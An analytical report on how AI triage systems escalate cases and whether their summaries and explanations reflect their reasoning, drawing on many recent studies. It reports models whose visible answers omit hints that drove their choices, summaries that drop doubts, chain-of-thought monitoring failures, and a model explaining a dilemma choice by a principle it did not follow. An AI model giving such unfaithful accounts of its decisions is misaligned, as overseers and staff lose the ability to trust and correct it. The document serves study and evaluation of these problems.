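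Managers can easily see needless escalations, because the senior reviewer reaches the same decision as the first reviewer. Missed escalations look like any other closed case unless someone rechecks a sample, so a manager who judges only by the errors they can see will probably push staff to escalate too little.

When serious cases are rare, overall accuracy can be high even if many of them are missed. *CORTEX* (2025), on computer-security alerts, cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false alarms. An analyst who closed every one of those alerts would be about 99% accurate and miss every attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests language models on several sets of alerts, including one with 30 false alarms and only five real attacks. A model that cleared all 30 false alarms but missed one attack, a fifth of the total, would still be 97% accurate on that set.

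A lenient definition of error can also hide missed escalations. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests language models on triage in Nigerian primary care. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 100% on a lenient safety measure because it never recommended treating an emergency patient at the clinic. But it downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from immediate referral to same-day referral, so it scored 23% on a stricter measure. A model that referred every patient immediately would score 100% on both measures, so a fair test also has to count needless referrals.

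### Three signs that a case needs another look

A reviewer's own doubt is the simplest signal to escalate a case, but it fails when she doesn't know what she has missed. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of doctors initially chose the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. 62% chose an urgent stress test within two to three days, and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Some doctors said they felt reassured because the patient's symptoms had gone.

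A summary can remove doubts that staff are right to have. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations slightly raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. A summary could instead raise useful doubts by stating what is still unsettled, such as whether "12" in the Mill Lane thread is a house number.

Another signal for escalation is the model's stated confidence. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the chance of being correct for five reasoning models and 0.48 for other models. A high correlation doesn't make the stated numbers accurate, since a model that always overstated its accuracy by ten points could have a perfect correlation. The models also adjusted their confidence too little for task difficulty. Reasoning models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5%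 in 61% of their answers, and the others did so in 91%. Such coarse numbers are of little use to a company that needs to distinguish a 4% risk from a 6% one.

How a developer asks a model for its confidence also affects how much certainty it expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it answered in words. However, readers can interpret the same words differently. In a case from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two AI judges read a model's hedged advice as a recommendation to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician thought the model had avoided giving a recommendation, when the patient needed a clear and urgent one. Keeping such hedges in a summary may leave the reader unsure what to do, but removing them would hide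 the model's doubt.

Companies can also run a model several times and escalate cases where its verdicts differ. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared how well such signals identified the posts on which human raters disagreed most, defined as the top quarter of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the signal ranks every disputed post above every other post.

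| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement between ten runs with the same instructions | 0.64 |
| Votes of five runs with different instructions | 0.66 |
| Votes of the five runs and similarity of their reasons | 0.72 |

The five runs used the same model, but each had instructions to emphasise a different concern, such as harm or free expression. The last method looks for runs that give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. Its advantage over comparing the reasons alone disappeared when Wawer and Chudziak gave all five runs identical instructions. Repeated runs can also make the same mistake. If a model lacks the context that "the Rat" is a quiz captain's nickname, all ten runs may confidently recommend removing the birthday post.

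These scores measure disagreement between people, not errors by the model. People can disagree about a post because the policy is unclear, and they can agree on a post that the model gets wrong. Disagreement was also too common to be a practical reason for escalation by itself. Fewer than four of the five runs agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so escalating all of those posts would overwhelm the senior reviewers.

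A summary of a single run doesn't show whether other runs disagreed. The moderator might see four sentences in favour of removal when three of ten runs recommended leaving the post up. If her screen showed the split and the main reason on each side, she would know that the case is doubtful and what to check.

### Systems that learn what to escalate

Developers can train a system on past cases to predict which ones need a person, instead of relying on one signal. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces one such approach, "learning to defer", to research from 2018. These systems account for the person's likely accuracy as well as the model's, since escalation does little good if the person would make the same mistake.

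Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when a moderation model was wrong. The second model used the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderation model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. The flags also suggest where to send a case, since a senior moderator can look for missing context but an unclear rule needs the policy team. The researchers left out features based on written reasoning because asking models to write out their reasoning made them more confident and their confidence less accurate.

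For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports that the learned system cut costs by 71% compared with the best simpler signal, the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. That figure is too high because the cost formula subtracts the cost of each error the system catches, even though caught errors were never added to the total. The table below counts each missed error and each review once. Its numbers of missed and needless escalations are calculated from the paper's scores for about 900 test cases with 150 errors. Its costs assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

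| Method | Escalated | Missed | Needless | Cost if error = 1, review = 0.64 | Cost if error = 40, review = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 6,000 |
| Gap between top two answers | 331 | 33 | 214 | 245 | 1,982 |
| Learned system | 148 | 45 | 43 | 140 | 2,096 |

With the paper's costs (0.64 for a review), the learned system is 43% cheaper than the simpler signal but only 7% cheaper than never escalating. With the 40-to-2 costs, the simpler signal does slightly better at these settings because it misses 12 fewer errors, though the company would want to retune both methods to escalate more. To choose well between them, the company would first need to decide how much worse an error is than a review.

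Language models don't reliably balance errors against escalations without help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini usually escalated a case only when its expected accuracy was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano usually escalated below 91%. A company that switched between them could greatly change its reviewers' workload without changing its policy. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. After special training, a small Qwen model made almost every choice correctly when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it scored about 84%, so it still needed a reliable estimate of the risk.

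Some systems instead change what the person sees. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes one that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. If it estimates that the person is, it can hide the AI's recommendation and show only the explanation. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding doubtful advice reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions overall but led clinicians to miss more real conditions.

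### Studies of triage work

In computer security, first-level analysts close alerts or escalate them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of organising an AI agent's reasoning for this job. Each agent starts from one alert and searches security records for evidence before deciding. The agents investigate the alerts themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether an analyst would escalate the right alerts after reading an agent's reasons.

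*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who each judged 16 alerts with AI recommendations. They were 65% accurate with a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with two or three sentences of reasons, 82% with both, and 78% when shown what would change the recommendation. Each format had only 96 judgements, so written reasons led to only about six more correct judgements than the confidence display. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much. Rajhans works for a security company, Palo Alto Networks. The bigger limitations here are that participants had to classify every alert and couldn't escalate, and that no group saw a recommendation alone.

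*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of live anti-money-laundering work at the Singapore bank OCBC, where three analysts reviewed customers suspected of moving money for criminals. A new statistical model selected the customers, and a language model turned the ten factors that most affected each customer's score into a list of red flags. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, up from 61% with the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies about 269 confirmed cases a month instead of 129.

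The new selection model could explain all of this improvement. An early version showed analysts charts instead of written reasons. Comparing the two would have helped isolate the effect of the text, but the paper gives no results for the charts. The analysts themselves also decided which cases were confirmed, after reading the red flags, so persuasive text could have raised the confirmation rate without improving their decisions. That rate also excludes suspects who never reached the analysts, and in a test on past cases the model missed about one in five known offenders.

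Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, required a model reviewing anti-money-laundering alerts to cite evidence and to list contradicting or missing evidence separately. On artificial data, the system found 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 47% of its escalations were needless. The format could give an investigator good grounds to escalate, but the researchers did not test it with human readers.

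The most worrying medical evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a language model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the model's, and 92% otherwise. This fits the concern that supporting material can end doubt whether or not the advice is right. But the physicians judged the support themselves, so those the model had already convinced may have been more likely to rate a source as supportive. The study also didn't measure whether they would have asked a colleague.

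Researchers have made proposals for moderation appeals but have apparently run no experiments with reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that models could give moderators reasons in hard cases and check whether the explanations sent to users are specific enough. Because an appeal is a second review, the reviewer should arguably see what the first moderator was unsure about. A summary written to justify the original decision may leave that out.

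### Testing the reasons separately

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, proposes comparing staff who see the AI's recommendation and reasons with staff who see only the recommendation. An employer could use this comparison to isolate the effect of the reasons. To learn how they affect escalation, the employer would have to give both groups an "escalate" button and include enough serious cases to measure how often staff miss them.

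With an error weighted at 40 units and a review at 2, each extra missed escalation causes a net loss of 38 units, because it avoids a review but leads to an error. Summaries would have to prevent 19 needless escalations to offset that loss.

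## Does the summary match the reasoning it summarises?

A doubt in the reasoning trace can prompt the Mill Lane moderator to escalate only if she sees it, and summarisers often lose doubts. When three language models summarised clinical documents in *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), only about a quarter of the findings kept their original level of certainty. There is less evidence on summaries of reasoning traces, but anyone who has both texts can compare them claim by claim. This comparison tests only whether the summary matches the trace, which may leave out what drove the model's output.

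### How a summary goes wrong

The Mill Lane summary omits the trace's remarks that the case is borderline and that the visit could mean neighbours going round to complain. It also presents comment 14 as the man's house number, where the trace has only "might be". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists dropped qualifiers among ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, along with merged claims, invented causes and over-generalisation.

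A summary can also contain a claim that isn't in the trace. The Mill Lane summary begins with the man's street, which the trace doesn't mention. The claim is true, because the post names Mill Lane, but the moderator could wrongly conclude that the street was part of the written reasoning.

It is harder to notice when a summary has tidied the order of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning in the trace first pointed towards leaving the post up, then switched to removal after comment 14. A summary could list the reasons for removal accurately without showing that the verdict depends on whether "12" is a house number. There is some justification for tidying, since participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) struggled to follow traces with branches or self-corrections.

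Readers of summaries seldom feel that anything is missing. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 25 people traces from DeepSeek R1 and another 25 short summaries of such traces. On a five-point scale, the summaries scored higher for having no major gaps or missing steps (4.54 against 3.33), although a summary leaves steps out by design. People also found the summaries much less mentally demanding (2.87 against 4.65), which is a fair reason for showing them.

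### Counting claims

A reviewer with both texts can check a summary in four steps:

1. Split the trace and the summary into single claims.
2. For each claim in the summary, look for a claim in the trace that supports it.
3. For each claim in the trace, look for it in the summary.
4. Compare how certain the matching claims sound.

The second and third steps give two figures:

Support = summary claims that the trace supports / all summary claims

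Coverage = trace claims that appear in the summary / all trace claims

The Mill Lane trace has eight claims. The weights in the last column come into use further on.

| Claim in the trace | Match in the summary | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The visit could be a threat | The call to visit reads as an invitation to intimidate him | 3 |
| 2. The visit could mean neighbours going round to complain | None | 3 |
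| 3. "Rat" may mean informer | None | 1 |
| 4. "12" might be the man's house number | A comment gives his house number | 3 |
| 5. If so, people can find him | He is identifiable | 1 |
| 6. The author had a post removed in March | None | 1 |
| 7. With no explicit violence, the case is borderline | None | 5 |
| 8. The post should come down | The post breaks the rule | 1 |

Four of the summary's five claims are in the table. The fifth, about the street, has no match in the trace. Support is therefore 4/5, or 80%, and coverage is 4/8, or 50%.

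The omission of claim 7 matters more than either figure, because that claim is relevant to whether to escalate. Neither figure looks alarming for a summary.

The 80% figure also relies on a lenient standard, because the summary omitted a "could", a "might" or an "if" from three of the four matching claims. If a match has to preserve the level of certainty, only the verdict passes, and support falls to 20%. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides six questions for this stricter check, including whether a summary overstates a conclusion by omitting words such as "may" or "suggests". Anyone who reports support should say which standard they used.

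The result also depends on how the text is split into claims. If claim 7 became two claims, one about violence and one about the case being borderline, coverage would fall to 4/9, or 44%. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted factual claims from articles, averaging from about 14 to 22 claims per article depending on the model. A company comparing two summarisers should therefore use the same splitter for both.

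Some tests measure only support. *LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented content in summaries of novels, includes a prompt with an instruction for the model not to deduct points for omissions. By that standard, a one-line summary of the Mill Lane trace, "The post should come down", would get a perfect score, although its coverage is 12.5%. Copying out the whole trace would score 100% on both support and coverage, so a fair comparison also has to consider length.

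Weighting the claims makes coverage better reflect what the moderator needs. In the table, claim 7 has a weight of 5 because it could justify escalation by itself. Claims that could change the verdict have a weight of 3, and the rest have a weight of 1, including the verdict, which is already on her screen. The weights add up to 18, and the claims in the summary account for 8 of that, so weighted coverage is 44%. If the summary included claim 7 instead of claim 5, plain coverage would still be 50%, but weighted coverage would rise to 67%.

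Even so, a summary can leave out the doubt and still score well if it includes enough minor claims. A longer summary with every claim except the seventh would have a weighted coverage of 72%, which is higher than the score of the version that includes the doubt. A company could avoid this by failing any summary that omits a claim with a weight of 5, whatever its score. Staff who know the policy should set the weights before they see the summary, or they may be tempted to excuse what it left out.

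### When a model does the matching

Checking thousands of summaries by hand would take too long, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared such judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection of summaries. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, disagreed on up to 28.6%. The annotator may have been wrong in some of these cases.

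An overall error rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Suppose a summariser writes 100 claims, of which the trace supports 80, and the judge gets 12 wrong. Measured support is 68% if all 12 errors are rejections of supported claims, but 92% if all 12 are acceptances of unsupported ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) therefore measures the two kinds of error separately when it tests eight judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them.

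If *s* is the true support, *a* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* is the share of supported claims that it rejects, then

Measured support = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

A company could estimate *a* and *b* by having staff label a few hundred claims, and then work backwards:

*s* = (measured support − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This corrects the average but doesn't identify the faulty claims. Suppose the trace supports 950 of 1,000 claims, and the judge misclassifies 12% of the supported claims and 12% of the unsupported ones. It will catch 44 of the 50 unsupported claims but also flag 114 supported ones, so 72% of its warnings will be false. Moderators who saw those warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

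*From Tokens to Semantics* combines two verdicts from GPT-4.1 and counts an error if either verdict reports one. This catches more errors than a single verdict but also raises more false alarms, and both runs may well miss the same errors because they use the same model.

Judges may be least accurate on expressions of doubt, where accuracy matters most. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort medical phrases into five levels of certainty, it was right 78.4% of the time and did worst on phrases meaning that something was possible. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the judge's verdicts on claims like the seventh.

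### Summaries of traces that researchers can read

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, studied summaries that replace most of a model's earlier reasoning so that the model can continue from a shorter text. They used fixed programs to extract and compare items from traces and summaries, which avoids the errors of a model judge. The table shows results for 512 samples of mathematical reasoning.

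| Summariser | Trace items kept | Summary items absent from the trace or in conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, up to 128 tokens | 11% | 13.0% |
| Untrained, up to 512 tokens | 22% | 29.5% |
| Trained, up to 512 tokens | 27% | 6.8% |

The low coverage may not be a fault, because this method condenses about 4,000 tokens into at most 512, and much of a mathematical trace may consist of calculations that didn't lead to the answer. It is more worrying that 29.5% of the items in the longer untrained summaries were absent from the trace or contradicted it. The shorter limit more than halved that share but also halved coverage, so a company that judged summaries only by whether the trace supported them would choose the version that leaves out the most.

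Training improved both figures. Cao and Xie gave the reasoning model only the summary and the last few lines of the trace, and rewarded the summariser when the model's predictions about what came next were nearly the same as those it made with the full trace. They used no human ratings, so the training did not reward summaries for sounding convincing to people.

The untrained summariser's share of bad items also depended on the task, ranging from 3.3% to 20.7% across three kinds of puzzle. These summarisers were small, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and wrote for another model instead of a human reader. A commercial summariser is probably more accurate, so the 29.5% is a poor estimate of its error rate, though still a reason to test it.

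*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared reasoning traces with the answers that users see. The comparison matters if a company takes its four sentences of reasons from the answer. The study gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong option. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

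The share of such omissions ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces mentioned the hint, but none of the 819 answers did. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, and words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear in a long trace by chance, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a company that uses gpt-oss should check the trace before it relies on the reasons in the answer.

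### How accurate are model-written summaries in general?

The clearest evidence on summaries that omit doubts comes from medicine. Du and colleagues collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 findings, each attached to a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of". They asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise each document for the next clinician, with or without an instruction to preserve uncertainty.

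| | No instruction | Told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Findings kept | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Kept findings with the same certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Kept findings turned into definite statements | 38–42% | 24–29% |

Multiplying the first two rows for each model shows that 23% to 24% of all findings survived with their certainty intact. The instruction raised this to 33% to 42%. It is easy to add, so a company should include it, but it doesn't solve most of the problem. The models made a finding sound less certain only about 2% of the time, so the changes in certainty won't cancel out over many cases.

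The exact percentages are less certain. Software labelled the phrases, and reviewers who checked a sample found 82% of the labels correct. About 35% of the findings were firm statements that something was absent, so the percentages don't measure only doubts. A missing finding isn't always an error, because a summary has to leave something out.

BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, would not have revealed the problem because it stayed at about 82% in every condition.

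Human writers still seem to do better at keeping the source's content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included Chinese fiction, science papers, news and European Union law. Crowd workers, who didn't know who had written each summary, ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

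On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for being informative and matching the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which asked people for one overall preference, often found model summaries as good as human ones. Their study didn't include reasoning traces, and no company would pay people to summarise every trace. But the results give a moderator good reason not to assume that a coherent summary is complete.

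The models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did. AI summaries may therefore rearrange reasoning less often than they leave out doubts, although a published article needs less rearranging than a reasoning trace.

In the science summaries, human writers added background that wasn't in the source. They scored below the models' average when the test allowed only claims from the source, but not when it also allowed outside knowledge. The stricter test is the right one for reasoning summaries, because even a true addition, like the street in the Mill Lane summary, misreports the reasoning.

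Checking one summary per case isn't enough either. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise the same news article 100 times with the same instructions and settings. The summaries' BERTScores, which measure similarity to a reference summary, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. BERTScore is a poor measure of accuracy, but a spread that wide suggests the summaries differed in content. A company testing a summariser should therefore generate and check several summaries of each trace. It should also store the summary the moderator saw, since a new one made for an appeal could differ.

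### What customers can't check

Customers of a hosted model can compare a summary with the case file, but without the trace they can't calculate support or coverage. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning in commercial systems was more detailed than the displayed summaries.

Even a clear pattern in the summaries is hard to interpret without the reasoning trace. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that summaries mentioned choosing and checking sources more often when the model was set to higher reasoning effort. The model may have done more checking, or the summariser may have picked out different parts of the trace. References weren't consistently more accurate when the summaries showed stronger signs of this behaviour.

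Sometimes there is no summary to check. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The displayed summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt, even though the models used 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning. The researchers scored only the final answers because they thought a compressed and possibly unfaithful summary was too unreliable to score.

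Providers have serious reasons for hiding traces. Copying and harmful content are two risks, and Panfilov and colleagues note that traces can also contain private data and reveal how a model's safeguards work. Publishing every trace would therefore be a bad way to let people check summaries.

A provider could publish support and coverage figures for its summariser, including how often it leaves out doubts, without releasing any reasoning traces. It could also let an outside auditor calculate the figures in confidence. Until a provider does either, its customers have to take its word that the summaries preserve the main ideas.

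## Does the explanation name what drove the model's decision?

A company that can't see a reasoning trace can still change a detail of a case, run the model again and, if the answer changes, check whether the original explanation mentioned that detail. For the Mill Lane post, it could delete the three user reports. If the model then recommends leaving the post up, the reports affected its decision, and a summary that cites only the street and the house number left out the cause. In a large experiment from 2026, models' traces acknowledged a planted hint in about 70% of the cases where it changed their answer. In another experiment, on medical files, a small model almost never acknowledged that a patient's sex had influenced its diagnosis.

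### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what drove a model's answer, so they add a cause of their own. The planted-hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
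4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Score = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose explanations never mentioned the cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

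Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

The higher figures don't show that models have improved since 2025, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may make a model more likely to mention them, and Young suggests that the two studies also differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement.

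That second difference can change the result. Young scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. In the other, software searched the traces for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged only the traces where it found none.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|---|
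| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces mention the professor's opinion, but by the stricter count it matters in barely half. The model can mention the professor, work through the problem, and then present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. Even a bare mention might prompt a moderator to check, so counting mentions has some value, but it can't show that she would learn how much the hint mattered.

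The low score for earlier answers suggests a risk in appeals. If a model reviews a removed post with the first verdict in the file, that verdict may influence the model much as a supposed earlier answer does. An explanation that doesn't mention the first verdict would make the appeal look more independent than it was.

All these figures are for reasoning traces. Models mention hints far less often in their visible answers, as Young also found, so a company that takes the model's reasons from the answer should expect less faithful explanations.

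### Switches that happen by chance

Some of the switches in step 3 happen by chance. Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and an irrelevant extra sentence can also change an answer. It would be unfair to mark down an explanation for omitting a hint that had no effect.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, deal with this by running each case many times with and without the hint. They then calculate the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must account for:

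Excess fraction = (rate of hinted answer with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

Corrected score = share of hinted answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / excess fraction, up to a maximum of 100%

Suppose a model picks option B in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 40 of 100 with it. The hint must account for at least 30 of those 40 answers, so the excess fraction is 75%. If 24 of the 40 explanations acknowledge the hint, the uncorrected score is 60%, and dividing it by 75% gives a corrected score of 80%.

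The corrected score could be too high. The hint may also have influenced some of the ten answers that the model would have given anyway, and some of the 24 acknowledgements may belong to those ten. A model could also score 100% by citing everything in its input as a reason, as Bürger and colleagues acknowledge. Penalising false mentions is difficult because a fact that doesn't favour one answer may still have pushed the model towards another.

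### Changing one fact in a case file

The same arithmetic works for facts that were in the file from the start. The Home Office's tool makes no recommendation on asylum claims, but suppose another tool recommended refusal in 70 of 100 runs on one claimant's file. A tester changes one fact at a time and runs the tool 100 times on each new version.

| Change to the file | Refusals per 100 runs | Fall in refusals | Original 70 explanations that cite the fact |
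|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | – | – |
| Different nationality | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Claimed asylum on arrival, not three months later | 52 | 18 | 35 |
| Conflicting dates corrected | 66 | 4 | 63 |

Nationality made the most difference, but only six explanations mention it. It must account for at least 30 of the 70 refusals, so its corrected score is 6/30, or 20%. The conflicting dates appear in 63 explanations, but correcting them prevented only four refusals, which could easily be due to chance. A caseworker who trusted these explanations would spend her time checking the dates.

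The test doesn't show that the model was wrong to consider nationality, since conditions in a claimant's home country are central to many claims. But the caseworker needs to know that nationality mattered so much, or she won't ask whether the model relied on current guidance about the country or on a stereotype.

Changing a single fact can also make a file contradict itself. If the tester changes a claimant's nationality but leaves the names of the home town and local police force, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the nationality. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. To avoid this problem, their paper compares real cases that differ in only one or two recorded features.

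A small effect is also hard to interpret. If the conflicting dates and the late claim were each enough for a refusal, correcting only one would not change the decision, even though both mattered. The tester would have to correct both at once to see their effect.

Bürger and colleagues removed single facts from medical files. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 items, such as the patient's age, medication and blood results. The researchers sampled up to 2,000 responses for each version of a file. Models often restate the whole file before they begin to reason, so another model judged whether each reasoning trace used the fact as a reason or only repeated it.

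Patient sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as a reason. In a second task with 48 possible conditions, the traces also included age and sex as reasons much less often than their effects warranted.

The 19% and 24% are averages over only those cases in which removing the fact made the correct diagnosis at least eight points less likely. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better. Still, a doctor reading these traces would have had no reason to ask whether the model was right to give the patient's sex so much weight.

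### Can a reader predict the next decision?

An explanation is also useful if it helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose the moderator reads that the model recommended removing the Mill Lane post because of the house number. She would predict that the model would still recommend removal if the user reports were missing, but not if comment 14 were missing. If the model does the opposite, the explanation has misled her about how the model works.

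Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which the reader uses an explanation to predict the output for an unedited input.

A reader can often guess correctly without an explanation, because many edits don't change the decision. The usual measure is therefore the improvement over having no explanation:

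Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

Normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If readers correctly predict 80% of the model's decisions without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is six percentage points. They could have gained at most 20, so the normalised gain is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues report the strongest evidence in favour of model explanations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would resign. Five other models then predicted how each would judge a similar case. Seeing the explanations made these predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations written for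 users.

The gain varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas, which are probably closer to content moderation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It said it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't.

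For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next decision wrong. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore think the models mostly had trouble describing complicated judgements and weren't hiding social bias.

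The normalised gain doesn't measure how much of an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the model family. For Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models'. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply, perhaps because different models weigh the same facts in similar ways.

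Mayne and colleagues take the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict the effects of edits and found no such advantage. After training on the same examples, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. The two studies tested different abilities, so both results could be right.

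Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations help people as well as language models predict a model's answers. They showed both groups a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, with or without its explanation, then asked what the model would answer to an altered question. Among the language models, explanations improved predictions by an average of about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, which needed less help. The predictors could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from answering more often.

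Post-hoc rationales, which are written after the answer, helped Hong and Roth's predictors slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it (31.5 points against 30.2 for the weaker predictor). A company therefore can't assume that staff will learn more about the model from an explanation written before the answer than from one written after it.

The results are less encouraging for open-ended work. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but that explanations of its medical suggestions needed much improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

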